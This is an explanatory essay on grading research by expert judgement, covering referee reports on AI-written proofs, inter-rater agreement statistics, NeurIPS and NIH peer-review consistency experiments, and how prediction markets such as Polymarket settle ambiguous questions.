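# Grading AI research when quality is a matter of expert judgement

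## What it means to grade research by expert judgement

Most research has no answer key, so an expert in the field reads the proof, paper or grant proposal and judges how good it is. Journals, prize committees and funding bodies all rely on these judgements. AI systems now also write proofs, conjectures, papers and proposals, and people want to know how good those are, ideally as a number. For open-ended research output, which has no single correct answer to compare it with, that number has to come from a resolver, meaning the person, panel or mechanism whose decision sets the grade.

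*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians refereed AI-written answers to ten unpublished research problems. Two referees read an answer by a system called ProofCouncil to the first problem, a question in mathematical logic. They could grade it as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. One referee wrote that "the solution is correct and there are essentially only expository concerns", and asked for minor revisions. The other called the proof essentially flawless, but said that a passage about its strategy, which the proof does not depend on, was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The editors settled on minor revisions.

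The editors had reserved the top grade for proofs with only stylistic faults, and "minor revisions" for proofs with a few errors that are easy to correct. Read literally, these definitions suggest that the two referees should have swapped grades. But neither referee broke a rule, because the editors had also said that a comprehensible and correct proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. That left the top two grades open. A resolver has discretion when they can decide either way, as here, without breaking the rule.

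How often experts agree depends partly on the scale they use. The two referees gave ProofCouncil's proof different grades on the four-grade scale, but both grades count as a pass, so they agreed completely on a pass/fail scale. Their disagreement therefore did not appear in the headline result. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right.

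### The questions inside a grade

A referee may be judging whether the work is correct, new, important or clear enough to follow, or whether it credits the earlier work it draws on. Work often does well on some of these criteria and badly on others. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered seven of ten new problems correctly, but that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A single grade would have combined the two results, but by then the referees were scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains.

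Asking reviewers to score each quality separately does not guarantee that they judge each one separately. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* compared the scores that the same reviewer gave for different qualities, and found a correlation of 0.63 between significance and originality, against 0.38 between originality and validity. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether original work tends to be more significant or reviewers form one impression and record it twice.

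According to Greiffenhagen, who studies how mathematicians referee, mathematics journals judge a paper's importance before checking its correctness. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether the proof works. It may only reflect somebody's research taste, the skill of telling which problems, ideas or results are worth pursuing.

In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) adds an easily overlooked question, which is whether the paper proves what its introduction claims. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist whose own proof of a number theory problem failed when he tried to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. According to Fukui, such a program settles correctness completely but fidelity to the paper's claims only in part, because people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. People also still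 have to judge significance, readability and the allocation of credit.

### Where discretion enters

A resolver's discretion enters at five points: choosing the items, writing the rule, applying it, combining the verdicts and hearing appeals.

The choice of problems affects a score before grading begins. For First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues tried candidate problems on several AI models and dropped two that followed quickly from published results; the models solved none of the ten that went into the test. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but the pass rate then describes only problems that earlier models had failed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 solutions graded by First Proof to test automatic proof checkers. To get trustworthy labels, it discarded one system's output and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left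 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. Referee agreement on this set is therefore 100% by construction, and a program that labeled every proof "flawed" would score 81%.

Some First Proof referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. The editors told them to consider whether they would be so confident in another expert's repair that they would not need to see it. A trusting referee and a suspicious one can answer that differently about the same gap. For the next batch, the organisers replaced the grading rule with a scale from −1 to 1 and a pass mark of 0.5, described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because a "pass" on the new scale can include minor errors and both the problems and the rubric (the written list of criteria)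 had changed.

Applying a rule involves deciding how carefully to check. In 95 interviews with Greiffenhagen, editors of mathematics journals openly acknowledged that peer review does not guarantee correctness. They value it because it "adds a bit of certainty".

Combining referees' verdicts into one grade takes judgement. The second-batch editors read the reports and issued one decision per proof. When the referees of another submission debated whether it deserved major revisions or rejection, the editors recorded a rejection. Using a fixed average takes this choice away from the editors, but the outcome then depends on the pass mark and the number of referees. With a pass mark of 0.5, a proof with scores of 1 and 0 passes, but it fails if a third referee also gives it 0.

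Finally, someone may contest the result. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, appeared in 2021 in his own institute's journal. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision to publish. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already reported a gap that they thought no small modification could repair, and, as Fukui recounts, mathematicians at large have not accepted the proof. The journal's decision was formally final, but the community in effect reconsidered it, even though no procedure provided for an appeal.

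### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to check resolvers is to give two of them the same items and compare their judgements. Suppose two referees read the same 100 papers and each accepts 20, including 8 that both accept.

| | Second referee accepts | Second referee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First referee accepts | 8 | 12 |
| First referee rejects | 12 | 68 |

They agree on 8 + 68 = 76 papers, so percent agreement is 76%, which sounds respectable. But two referees who each accepted 20 papers at random would agree on most papers too, simply because both reject so many. They would both accept with probability 0.2 × 0.2 and both reject with probability 0.8 × 0.8, which adds up to 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the referees cover:

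kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The authors of accepted papers would probably care more about another number in the table: 12 of each referee's 20 acceptances, or 60%, are papers that the other referee rejected. (The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice run this experiment with whole committees, and the figure there was about half.)

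A kappa of 0.25 is better than usual. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. Some researchers blame the statistic. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that reviewers look much better under alternatives to Cohen's kappa, such as one by Gwet. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement for the table above at 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the same 100 papers score (0.76 − 0.32) / 0.68 = 0.65. The referees are no better at picking the same papers, though. The score is higher mostly because it gives them more credit for the 68 papers that neither wanted, so it is worth asking for the whole table when someone quotes a single coefficient.

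This form of kappa suits yes/no verdicts. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between the judges or from noise. At 0.3, less than a third of the variation comes from differences between the papers. Percent agreement can overstate reliability for numerical scores too. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* reports that 86% of paired scores matched or differed by one point on a six-point scale, but the consistency between reviewers was only about 0.4. Both can be true because two reviewers who each flipped a coin between 4 and 5 for every paper would never differ by more than a point, even though their scores would contain no information about the papers.

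Averaging several judges helps, because independent errors partly cancel. If r is the reliability of a single judge, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.3, slightly below the mean of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for correlation-type measures, two judges together reach a reliability of 0.46, three reach 0.56, and nine reach 0.79, so it takes ten to pass 0.8. Panels of two or three, which are normal in peer review, fall well short of 0.8 unless the individual judges are much more consistent, as they may well be when the only question is whether a proof is correct.

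### Judges who agree and are wrong

All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether repeated judgements give the same verdict. A panel can be reliable without being valid, meaning that its verdicts are right. For example, two referees who are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes will agree on every paper and still be wrong about 20% of them.

Experts in a field often make the same mistakes because they have read the same papers and trust the same people. Fukui recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky published a major paper and noticed only years later that its proof relied on a faulty lemma. Nobody else had caught the error, because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical steps in detail. More readers of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that the 0.3 in the last example reflects half real quality and half a fashion that all the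 judges follow. Ten judges still reach a reliability of 0.81, but even an unlimited panel, with a reliability of 1, would produce scores that correlate with quality at only about 0.71.

Statistical methods dating back to 1979, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), can estimate the true labels and each judge's reliability at the same time. They can identify one judge whose bias differs from the rest, but they can't distinguish a bias that all the judges share from the truth.

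Experts ought to agree most in mathematics, because a proof either works or doesn't. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked whether peer review in mathematics differs from that in other disciplines. They found considerably higher agreement between reviewers (measured by kappa) at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science than earlier studies had found in clinical neuroscience and information science. Benedikt Löwe, one of the three, later argued that this higher agreement doesn't show that mathematicians are good at spotting errors.

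Löwe uses a toy model in which some share of submissions has a fatal flaw. A referee spots such a flaw with a fixed probability and then rejects the paper. A referee who sees no flaw decides on taste (is the paper interesting, does it suit the journal?) and accepts with some other fixed probability. In this model, referees who differ in how well they spot fatal flaws can have the same kappa. Kappa is 0.14 when 20% of papers have a fatal flaw and referees never miss one, but accept only 45% of the papers in which they see nothing wrong. It is also 0.14 when 29.5% of papers have a fatal flaw and referees miss one in five, but accept half of the papers in which they see nothing wrong. With a more selective journal and fewer flawed papers, referees who never miss a fatal flaw can have a kappa as low as 0.04. If referees share the same tastes, kappa rises and depends even less on their skill at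 finding errors, which is one possible explanation for the high values in mathematics.

The problem arises because a single verdict combines correctness with taste. If referees in the model accept every paper in which they find no flaw, taste no longer affects the verdict, and kappa becomes quite a good guide to how often they catch errors, as long as fewer than half the papers are flawed. This is a strong practical reason to collect a separate score for correctness.

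### Beating the human agreement rate

Benchmarks for AI systems usually treat a human verdict as the correct answer, called the gold label, and report how often other experts match it. This agreement rate often appears on charts as "human performance", the score a model has to beat. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that many benchmarks report agreement with human labels as if it were accuracy, which is measured against a truth that nobody observes.

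Suppose each item has two possible answers, one of them right, and two judges with independent errors are each right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A judge who is always right matches the gold label exactly when the labeller was right, and so scores 80% on a test where "human performance" is 68%. The gap is (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is positive whenever q lies between one half and 1. A perfect judge can score above 80% only by luck, and a model that does so consistently has learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

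The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a benchmark of researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals, gives 77% agreement as expert human performance, which would mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all items are equally hard. If half the items are obvious and judges can only guess on the rest, they agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%. In that extreme case, a perfect judge would agree with the experts no more often than they agree with each other.

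Models sometimes score higher than the humans who supply the labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Richie and colleagues in which models reached 67% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, on a task where humans reached 57%. Low agreement between people therefore puts no hard ceiling on a model's score, but it does make the score hard to interpret. If the labels are right only 60% of the time, a perfect judge would score about 60% and a coin flip would score 50%, and with 100 items the margin of error is about ten points either way.

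This calculation assumes that there is a correct answer. There is one when the question is whether a proof is correct, but this is much less clear when the question is how important a conjecture is or how promising a research plan is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* describes a growing body of work in which researchers doubt that every item has a single true label. Baig and colleagues concede that it is unclear what the ground truth should be when researchers disagree, so they look for cases where people agree.

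If there is no fact about which research is better, kappa and the intraclass correlation still make sense, since neither assumes a correct answer. Spearman–Brown still predicts how well one panel's average will match another's. The formula for agreement also still holds, but q is now the share of experts who hold the majority view. When 80% of experts prefer one proposal to another, two experts picked at random agree 68% of the time, and a model that always names the majority's favourite matches a random expert 80% of the time. These are the same numbers as before. A model that scores above the human agreement rate may judge research better than the experts do, or it may be good at guessing how they would vote, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

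## Peer review experiments that made the same decision twice

The agreement figures above compare one referee with another, but conferences and funders usually decide by committee. Several reviewers score and discuss the work, and a senior colleague makes the decision. To see how much the outcome depends on who is on the committee, organisers have to run the whole process twice on the same papers, with different committees.

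In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS (then called NIPS), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their reviewers into two separate committees and sent 166 papers, a tenth of the submissions, to both. A paper that either committee accepted got into the conference. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Because each committee rejected about three papers in four, the disagreement rate among acceptances is more informative. Of the 87 acceptances the two committees made in total, 43, or almost exactly half, were for papers the other committee rejected.

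In *The NIPS experiment*, machine-learning researcher John Langford suggested calling this share "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60%. A 2014 blog post, also called *The NIPS Experiment*, reports Eric Price's estimate of 57%. These early figures are too high because they combine the announced disagreement rate with the conference's overall acceptance rate of about 22%, and the two committees accepted a somewhat larger share of the papers they both reviewed. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rates, arbitrariness would have been 74%, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance.

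NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, again about a tenth of the submissions, so the conference had grown roughly fivefold since the first one. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) asked whether its decisions had become worse as it grew.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
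| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected at random | 74% | 77% |

They found no sign that growth had made reviewing noisier. Cohen's kappa, computed from these counts, is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. However, the 2014 sample was small, and its split rate has a margin of error of almost seven points, so a modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

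The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee would have picked 29 papers for talks and spotlights and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about one paper on both. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would also make it more arbitrary.

Reviewing every paper twice takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for easier ways to estimate how often two committees would disagree. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates this using reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation for 2021 gives almost exactly the 23% that NeurIPS observed. The match is encouraging, but a single number from a different conference is a weak test because the disagreement rate depends heavily on how many papers get in.

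### What a reviewer's score contains

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence went back to their data to ask where the disagreement came from. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers see in common + this reviewer's usual generosity + this reviewer's own view of this paper

Because each reviewer scores several papers and each paper has several reviewers, a statistical model can estimate how much each part of a score varies. Generosity accounted for the least variation, and it is also the easiest part to correct for, since a reviewer who marks every paper a point too low stands out. The rest of the variation split about equally between the part reviewers share and each reviewer's own view, which is why half of a NeurIPS score is said to be subjective.

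If half of the corrected score is shared, a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.5, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75 for the average of three. But *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.55 between the two committees' average corrected scores for the same papers. Even with two independent reviewers per committee, the correlation should have been 0.67. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and adjusted their own, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

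The lower correlation, 0.55, fits the decisions well. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top 22.5%, then at this correlation each accepts about 49% of the papers the other accepts, close to what happened in both years. If they accept only the top 10%, the overlap falls to about 36%, although the reviewers are no worse. Being more selective makes decisions more arbitrary because fewer papers are far enough above a higher bar to be safe from one unlucky review.

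Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with later citations and found no correlation among accepted papers. They then traced where the rejected papers had eventually appeared, and found that those with higher scores received more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

### Grant panels and the effect of discussion

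Grant reviewers have a harder job because they judge research that has not happened yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, although all received the same instructions. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed.

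An earlier analysis from the same project examined what happens when reviewers discuss applications. At the NIH, three assigned reviewers first score each application from 1 (best) to 9, and the panel discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications. Then the three announce their final scores and everyone votes. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) convened four panels with 42 reviewers in total and recorded their meetings. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. "Within panels" compares individual members' scores, and "between panels" compares the panels' averages.

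| | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, final vote | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before the meetings, averaging scores raised reliability about as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Across all panels, alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers and 0.23 for averages of three, close to the predicted 0.22. Discussion then made scores more alike within each panel but less alike between panels. For example, three panels gave one application preliminary averages of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3, and final averages of 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1 after discussion.

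Agreement within panels rose partly because of the voting rules. Members who were not assigned to an application normally vote within the range that its three reviewers have just announced, and must say so if they go outside it. The fall in agreement between panels is also less certain than the coefficients suggest, because the applications that a panel did not discuss have preliminary scores but no final ones. A fairer comparison uses the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion (p = 0.051). This is borderline evidence that discussion moves panels further apart, and it does not support the usual assumption that discussion brings them closer together.

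The recordings suggest that the panels diverged because each worked out its own scoring standard as it went along. The NIH attaches an adjective to each score but leaves reviewers to decide what separates "exceptional" from "outstanding". Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which members justified or challenged a score. If these exchanges lead a panel to a stricter reading of the scale, its members will score consistently with each other but not with other panels.

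They also describe a similar Finnish experiment, in which Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve reliability there either. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers of proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie grants agreed closely both before and after they met. But the paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, since scores that are nearly all high will be close together.

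### Why reviewers agree more on the worst papers

In 2021, each NeurIPS committee confirmed about 85% of the other's rejections but only 49% of its acceptances. A committee choosing at random would have confirmed 77% of the rejections and 23% of the acceptances, so in both cases the real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. These two fractions always match when there are only two verdicts, so testing whether reviewers recognise bad papers more easily than good ones requires scores rather than accept/reject counts.

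*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports scores for grant applications on a scale where 1 is best, and treats anything below 2.0 as fundable. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications and 33–35% for the top ones, even though their scores differed more for the poorer applications. Two reviewers who rate a proposal "fair" and "deficient" both reject it, while the same one-point gap between "excellent" and "good" puts them on opposite sides of the funding line. Some of the apparent agreement on poor applications therefore only reflects where that line is.

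Another part of the explanation is that the best applications are close in quality. Suppose that quality across all applications has a variance of 1 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 1.5, so the reliability of one reviewer is 1/2.5 = 0.4. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance among the best 18% of applications is about 0.21. With the same error variance, the reliability of one reviewer on those applications is 0.21/1.71, or about 0.12.

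Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) raised this objection to the NIH result in *When zero may not be zero*. All 25 applications in that experiment had eventually won funding, which places them in roughly the top 18%. The estimated reliability of zero had a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14, so it is consistent with the ordinary reviewers in the calculation above. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above 0.6 over the full range of applications, including 2,076 real ones to the NIH.

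In the companion note *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score on 72 proposals with three reviewers each, then repeated the estimate for smaller and smaller groups of the best proposals. Reliability was about 0.4 for the full set and often close to zero among the top proposals. This probably overstates the problem, because they picked the best proposals using the same scores whose reliability they were estimating, which guarantees that the selected proposals have similar average scores.

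The objection is a stronger defence of peer review in general than of funding decisions. Erosheva and colleagues say that the share of applications funded can now be below a tenth. At that rate, reviewers have to choose among the proposals they find hardest to tell apart. UW–Madison, where the NIH experiment's researchers worked, described the result in these narrower terms, saying that once the weaker proposals were gone, the scores could not separate the rest. The researchers suggested a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the winners are drawn at random from the others.

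A narrow range cannot be the full explanation, because it would affect the bottom of a bell curve as much as the top. Erosheva and colleagues found that reliability estimates of zero were more likely among the best proposals than among the worst. One plausible reason is that bad work varies more, from slightly disappointing to hopeless, while good work clusters near the top of the scale. Flaws are also easier to agree on than merits. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so two reviewers who find different errors will still both reject it. To agree that a paper is outstanding, they have to be satisfied with everything and impressed by much the same thing.

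The 2014 citation result needs the same caution. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores than rejected ones, so the correlation between scores and citations would be weaker for accepted papers even if reviewers judged both groups equally well.

### Noise or different values

Suppose two reviewers give a paper 4 and 8 out of 10. One of them may have misread it or been in a bad mood, and the obvious remedy is then to ask more reviewers and average their scores. Or both may have read it carefully, but one cares about rigour and the other about new ideas. In that case the average of 6 matches neither reviewer's opinion, and a funder that relies on it will tend to favour work that everyone finds acceptable over work that some experts find exciting.

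Several researchers defend disagreement on these grounds. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement shows that reviewers "are not properly selected for diversity". An editor who pairs a specialist with a generalist will get less agreement and may well make a better decision. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for a study of Norwegian grant reviews, calls some disagreement desirable because no reviewer has a complete overview of a field. These are good reasons to want reviewers who value different things, but they aren't evidence that such differences explain the disagreement we see.

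Reviewers agree no better on originality or methodology than on overall merit, and sometimes worse, as Erosheva and colleagues note. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers disagree because they have different values. If that were the reason, they might be expected to agree that a proposal was original but methodologically weak, say, and then weigh those two facts differently. Reviewers in the NIH experiment did not agree on strengths and weaknesses either. People may also mean different things by originality, which would fit the "different values" explanation but make the disagreement look less like a useful division of labour.

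Differences in values should also follow differences in background to some extent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, carried out the Norwegian plan on 134,991 reviews from four funders, testing whether agreement depended on factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, for example, but most of the effects were small, so funders can't predict much of the disagreement from reviewers' CVs.

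The meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues found similar results for journals. Neither the discipline nor hiding authors' names from reviewers had a detectable effect on agreement, but the data were limited. Only 3 of the 44 coefficients came from journals known to hide authors' names, and only 7 came from the natural sciences. The clearest finding was that studies covering more manuscripts reported lower agreement. The predicted reliability falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for one of 500, presumably because small studies are more likely to be published when they find high agreement. The meta-analysis's average reliability of 0.34 is therefore probably too high.

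Some evidence that review scores are noisy comes from authors' rankings of their own papers. *Change the Funnel* describes work by Su and colleagues, who asked authors to rank their 2023 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICML. Scores adjusted to fit those rankings predicted the expected review score better than the raw scores did, so the raw scores contain errors that someone who knows the papers well can help correct. However, the adjusted scores get closer to the average reviewer's opinion, which might still be a poor guide to a paper's worth.

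The effect of discussion is harder to explain as noise. If reviewers disagreed mainly because some had overlooked a flaw, discussion should have exposed it in every panel and moved them all towards the same score. The panels did not converge, which suggests that reviewers had differences of opinion that facts don't settle, although a forceful panel member could produce the same pattern.

Noise probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these experiments because each of them showed the same paper to different people. The "subjective" half in Cortes and Lawrence's model includes both a reviewer's lasting convictions and their mood at the time. To separate the two, the same reviewer would have to score the same paper again after forgetting the first score, since only the convictions would still affect the second score.

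The text of the reviews may also help explain why the committees disagreed. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) takes 298 of the papers that NeurIPS reviewed twice in 2021 and uses a language model to split their reviews and decision notes into 25,868 claims. Each claim gets a label, such as fact, evaluation or request, so that the two committees can be compared claim by claim. The comparison can separate oversights, where only one committee noticed a flaw, from differences in judgement, where both noticed it but only one thought it fatal.

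### Reviews written with AI

Both NeurIPS experiments took place before ChatGPT, so their figures describe committees of people who wrote their own reviews. AI models would probably disagree less. *APRES* (2026) compared the decisions of different models and found less disagreement than the 23% and 26% at NeurIPS, especially between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses the agreement between reviewers of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences as a broader human baseline.

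A model could easily beat either yardstick without judging papers well. A model that accepted every paper would never disagree with itself. Models from the same family also share much of their training, and so probably many of their mistakes. If reviewers on two committees relied on the same model, the committees might well disagree on fewer than 23% of papers, but both would miss whatever the model missed.

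## How forecasting platforms and bets settle ambiguous questions

Forecasting platforms have a harder problem than referees and grant reviewers, who rarely gain money from a particular verdict. People bet on questions such as whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and a resolver then has to decide whether it did. Most questions are easy to settle. UMA, which settles questions for the prediction market Polymarket, reports that 99.8% of its cases end without a vote. The rest are useful for studying a resolver's discretion, because everyone can read the rule in advance and the price shows how traders expect the resolver to apply it.

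### Who decides

On Manifold, where people bet play money called mana, whoever writes a question normally settles it too. Authors know what they meant to ask and can answer traders' queries. They can also lose interest, bet on their own question or change their minds, so Manifold's moderators sometimes step in.

Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of placing bets, and the platform's staff usually decide the answers. For questions that need judgement, staff can appoint a "resolution council" of one or more trusted people. They can also close a question without an answer. They call it ambiguous if they cannot tell what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question was badly written.

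Kalshi, a US-regulated real-money exchange, writes a contract for each question. According to *Strange Judges*, it settles disputes in house, so a trader with a grievance knows which company to blame, but Kalshi is also interpreting a contract it wrote. Polymarket leaves disputes to the mostly anonymous holders of UMA's digital token. Polymarket's terms of use state that it "is not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts".

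### From a proposed answer to a vote

A Polymarket share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 20 cents implies roughly a 20% chance. Polymarket and UMA describe the steps from event to payout as follows.

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours anyone can dispute the proposal by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
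3. After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders.
4. Traders and voters argue for a day or two on Discord, a chat service.
5. Holders who have staked tokens (locked them up in order to vote) submit secret votes within 24 hours and reveal them in the next 24. A holder with more tokens has more votes.
6. An answer wins once 65% of all staked tokens back it. Those who voted against it, or did not vote, lose part of their stake to the majority.

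The bond deters careless proposals, perhaps too strongly. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the proposer's reward at $2. Someone with no other interest in the question therefore risks $750 to earn $2. That is worth doing only if the chance of losing the bond is below 2/752, or about 0.27%. Disinterested people will therefore propose answers to obvious questions and leave the doubtful ones to traders who hold shares and want to be paid.

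The penalties have a similar problem, because UMA has no separate record of what is true and can only penalise voters for disagreeing with the majority. The penalties are supposed to make people vote for the truth, on the theory that it is the easiest answer for strangers to converge on. But a voter who is sure that the answer is Yes, and equally sure that most others will vote No, saves money by voting No.

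For the same reason, a lopsided vote is weak evidence that the question was clear. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) covers a dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power, and many traders were furious. If two referees agreed on 98.6% of papers, that would be strong evidence of reliability, because referees, unlike UMA voters, aren't fined for being in the minority.

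Secret voting is meant to stop voters from copying each other, but they can still announce their votes. Barron's (2026) reports that on 29 March 2026, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for "Yes" on Discord in a market on whether Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken. Polymarket's odds rose to 96.5% that evening, although there was no fresh news of a conversation. Two UMA voters also had positions in that market.

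### What a voter with shares can gain

Suppose a voter has staked UMA tokens worth $1 million and also owns 500,000 "No" shares in a market where the right answer is Yes. Assume, for illustration, that voting with the minority costs 0.1% of the stake, or $1,000. Leaving aside what they originally paid for the shares, the voter ends up with:

| | Yes wins | No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Votes Yes (the right answer) | $0 | $499,000 |
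| Votes No | −$1,000 | $500,000 |

A dishonest vote can be worth more on average than an honest one even if it only slightly raises the chance of a wrong ruling, for example from 4% to 5%. In that case, an honest vote is worth 0.04 × $499,000 = $19,960 on average, and a dishonest one is worth 0.05 × $500,000 − 0.95 × $1,000 = $24,050, though the voter will probably lose either way.

UMA's main defence is that a corrupt ruling would destroy confidence in its token. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they would bear part of the loss themselves. In this example, the token would have to fall by half to cancel a $500,000 gain. It might fall that far if voters declared the wrong winner of a presidential election. A doubtful ruling on an ambiguous question is much less likely to drive anyone away, so the deterrent is weakest where voters have the most discretion.

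A Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records found that conflicts of interest among UMA voters are common. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The Defiant adds that in most disputes, more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The true share may well be higher, because the analysis could miss voters who trade through accounts not linked to them. But a voter with a stake may still have voted for the right answer, or may have had too few tokens to change the result.

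Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion". He also argues, in a report by Craig, that voters want the system to stay healthy in the long run. That is plausible for routine cases, which are worth little compared with a voter's future income from staking, but less convincing when one market is worth more to a voter than years of rewards. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate Polymarket's process, so a court may now consider the question.

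### A minerals deal and a suit

In March 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the price of "Yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had announced no agreement. UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes", and traders who had bet about $7 million between them suspected that one large token holder had forced the result. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but gave no refunds. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

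This ruling is hard to support on any reading of the question. Both the wording and the obvious purpose pointed to "No", so the rule left the voters no discretion. They got it wrong, and nobody could overrule them.

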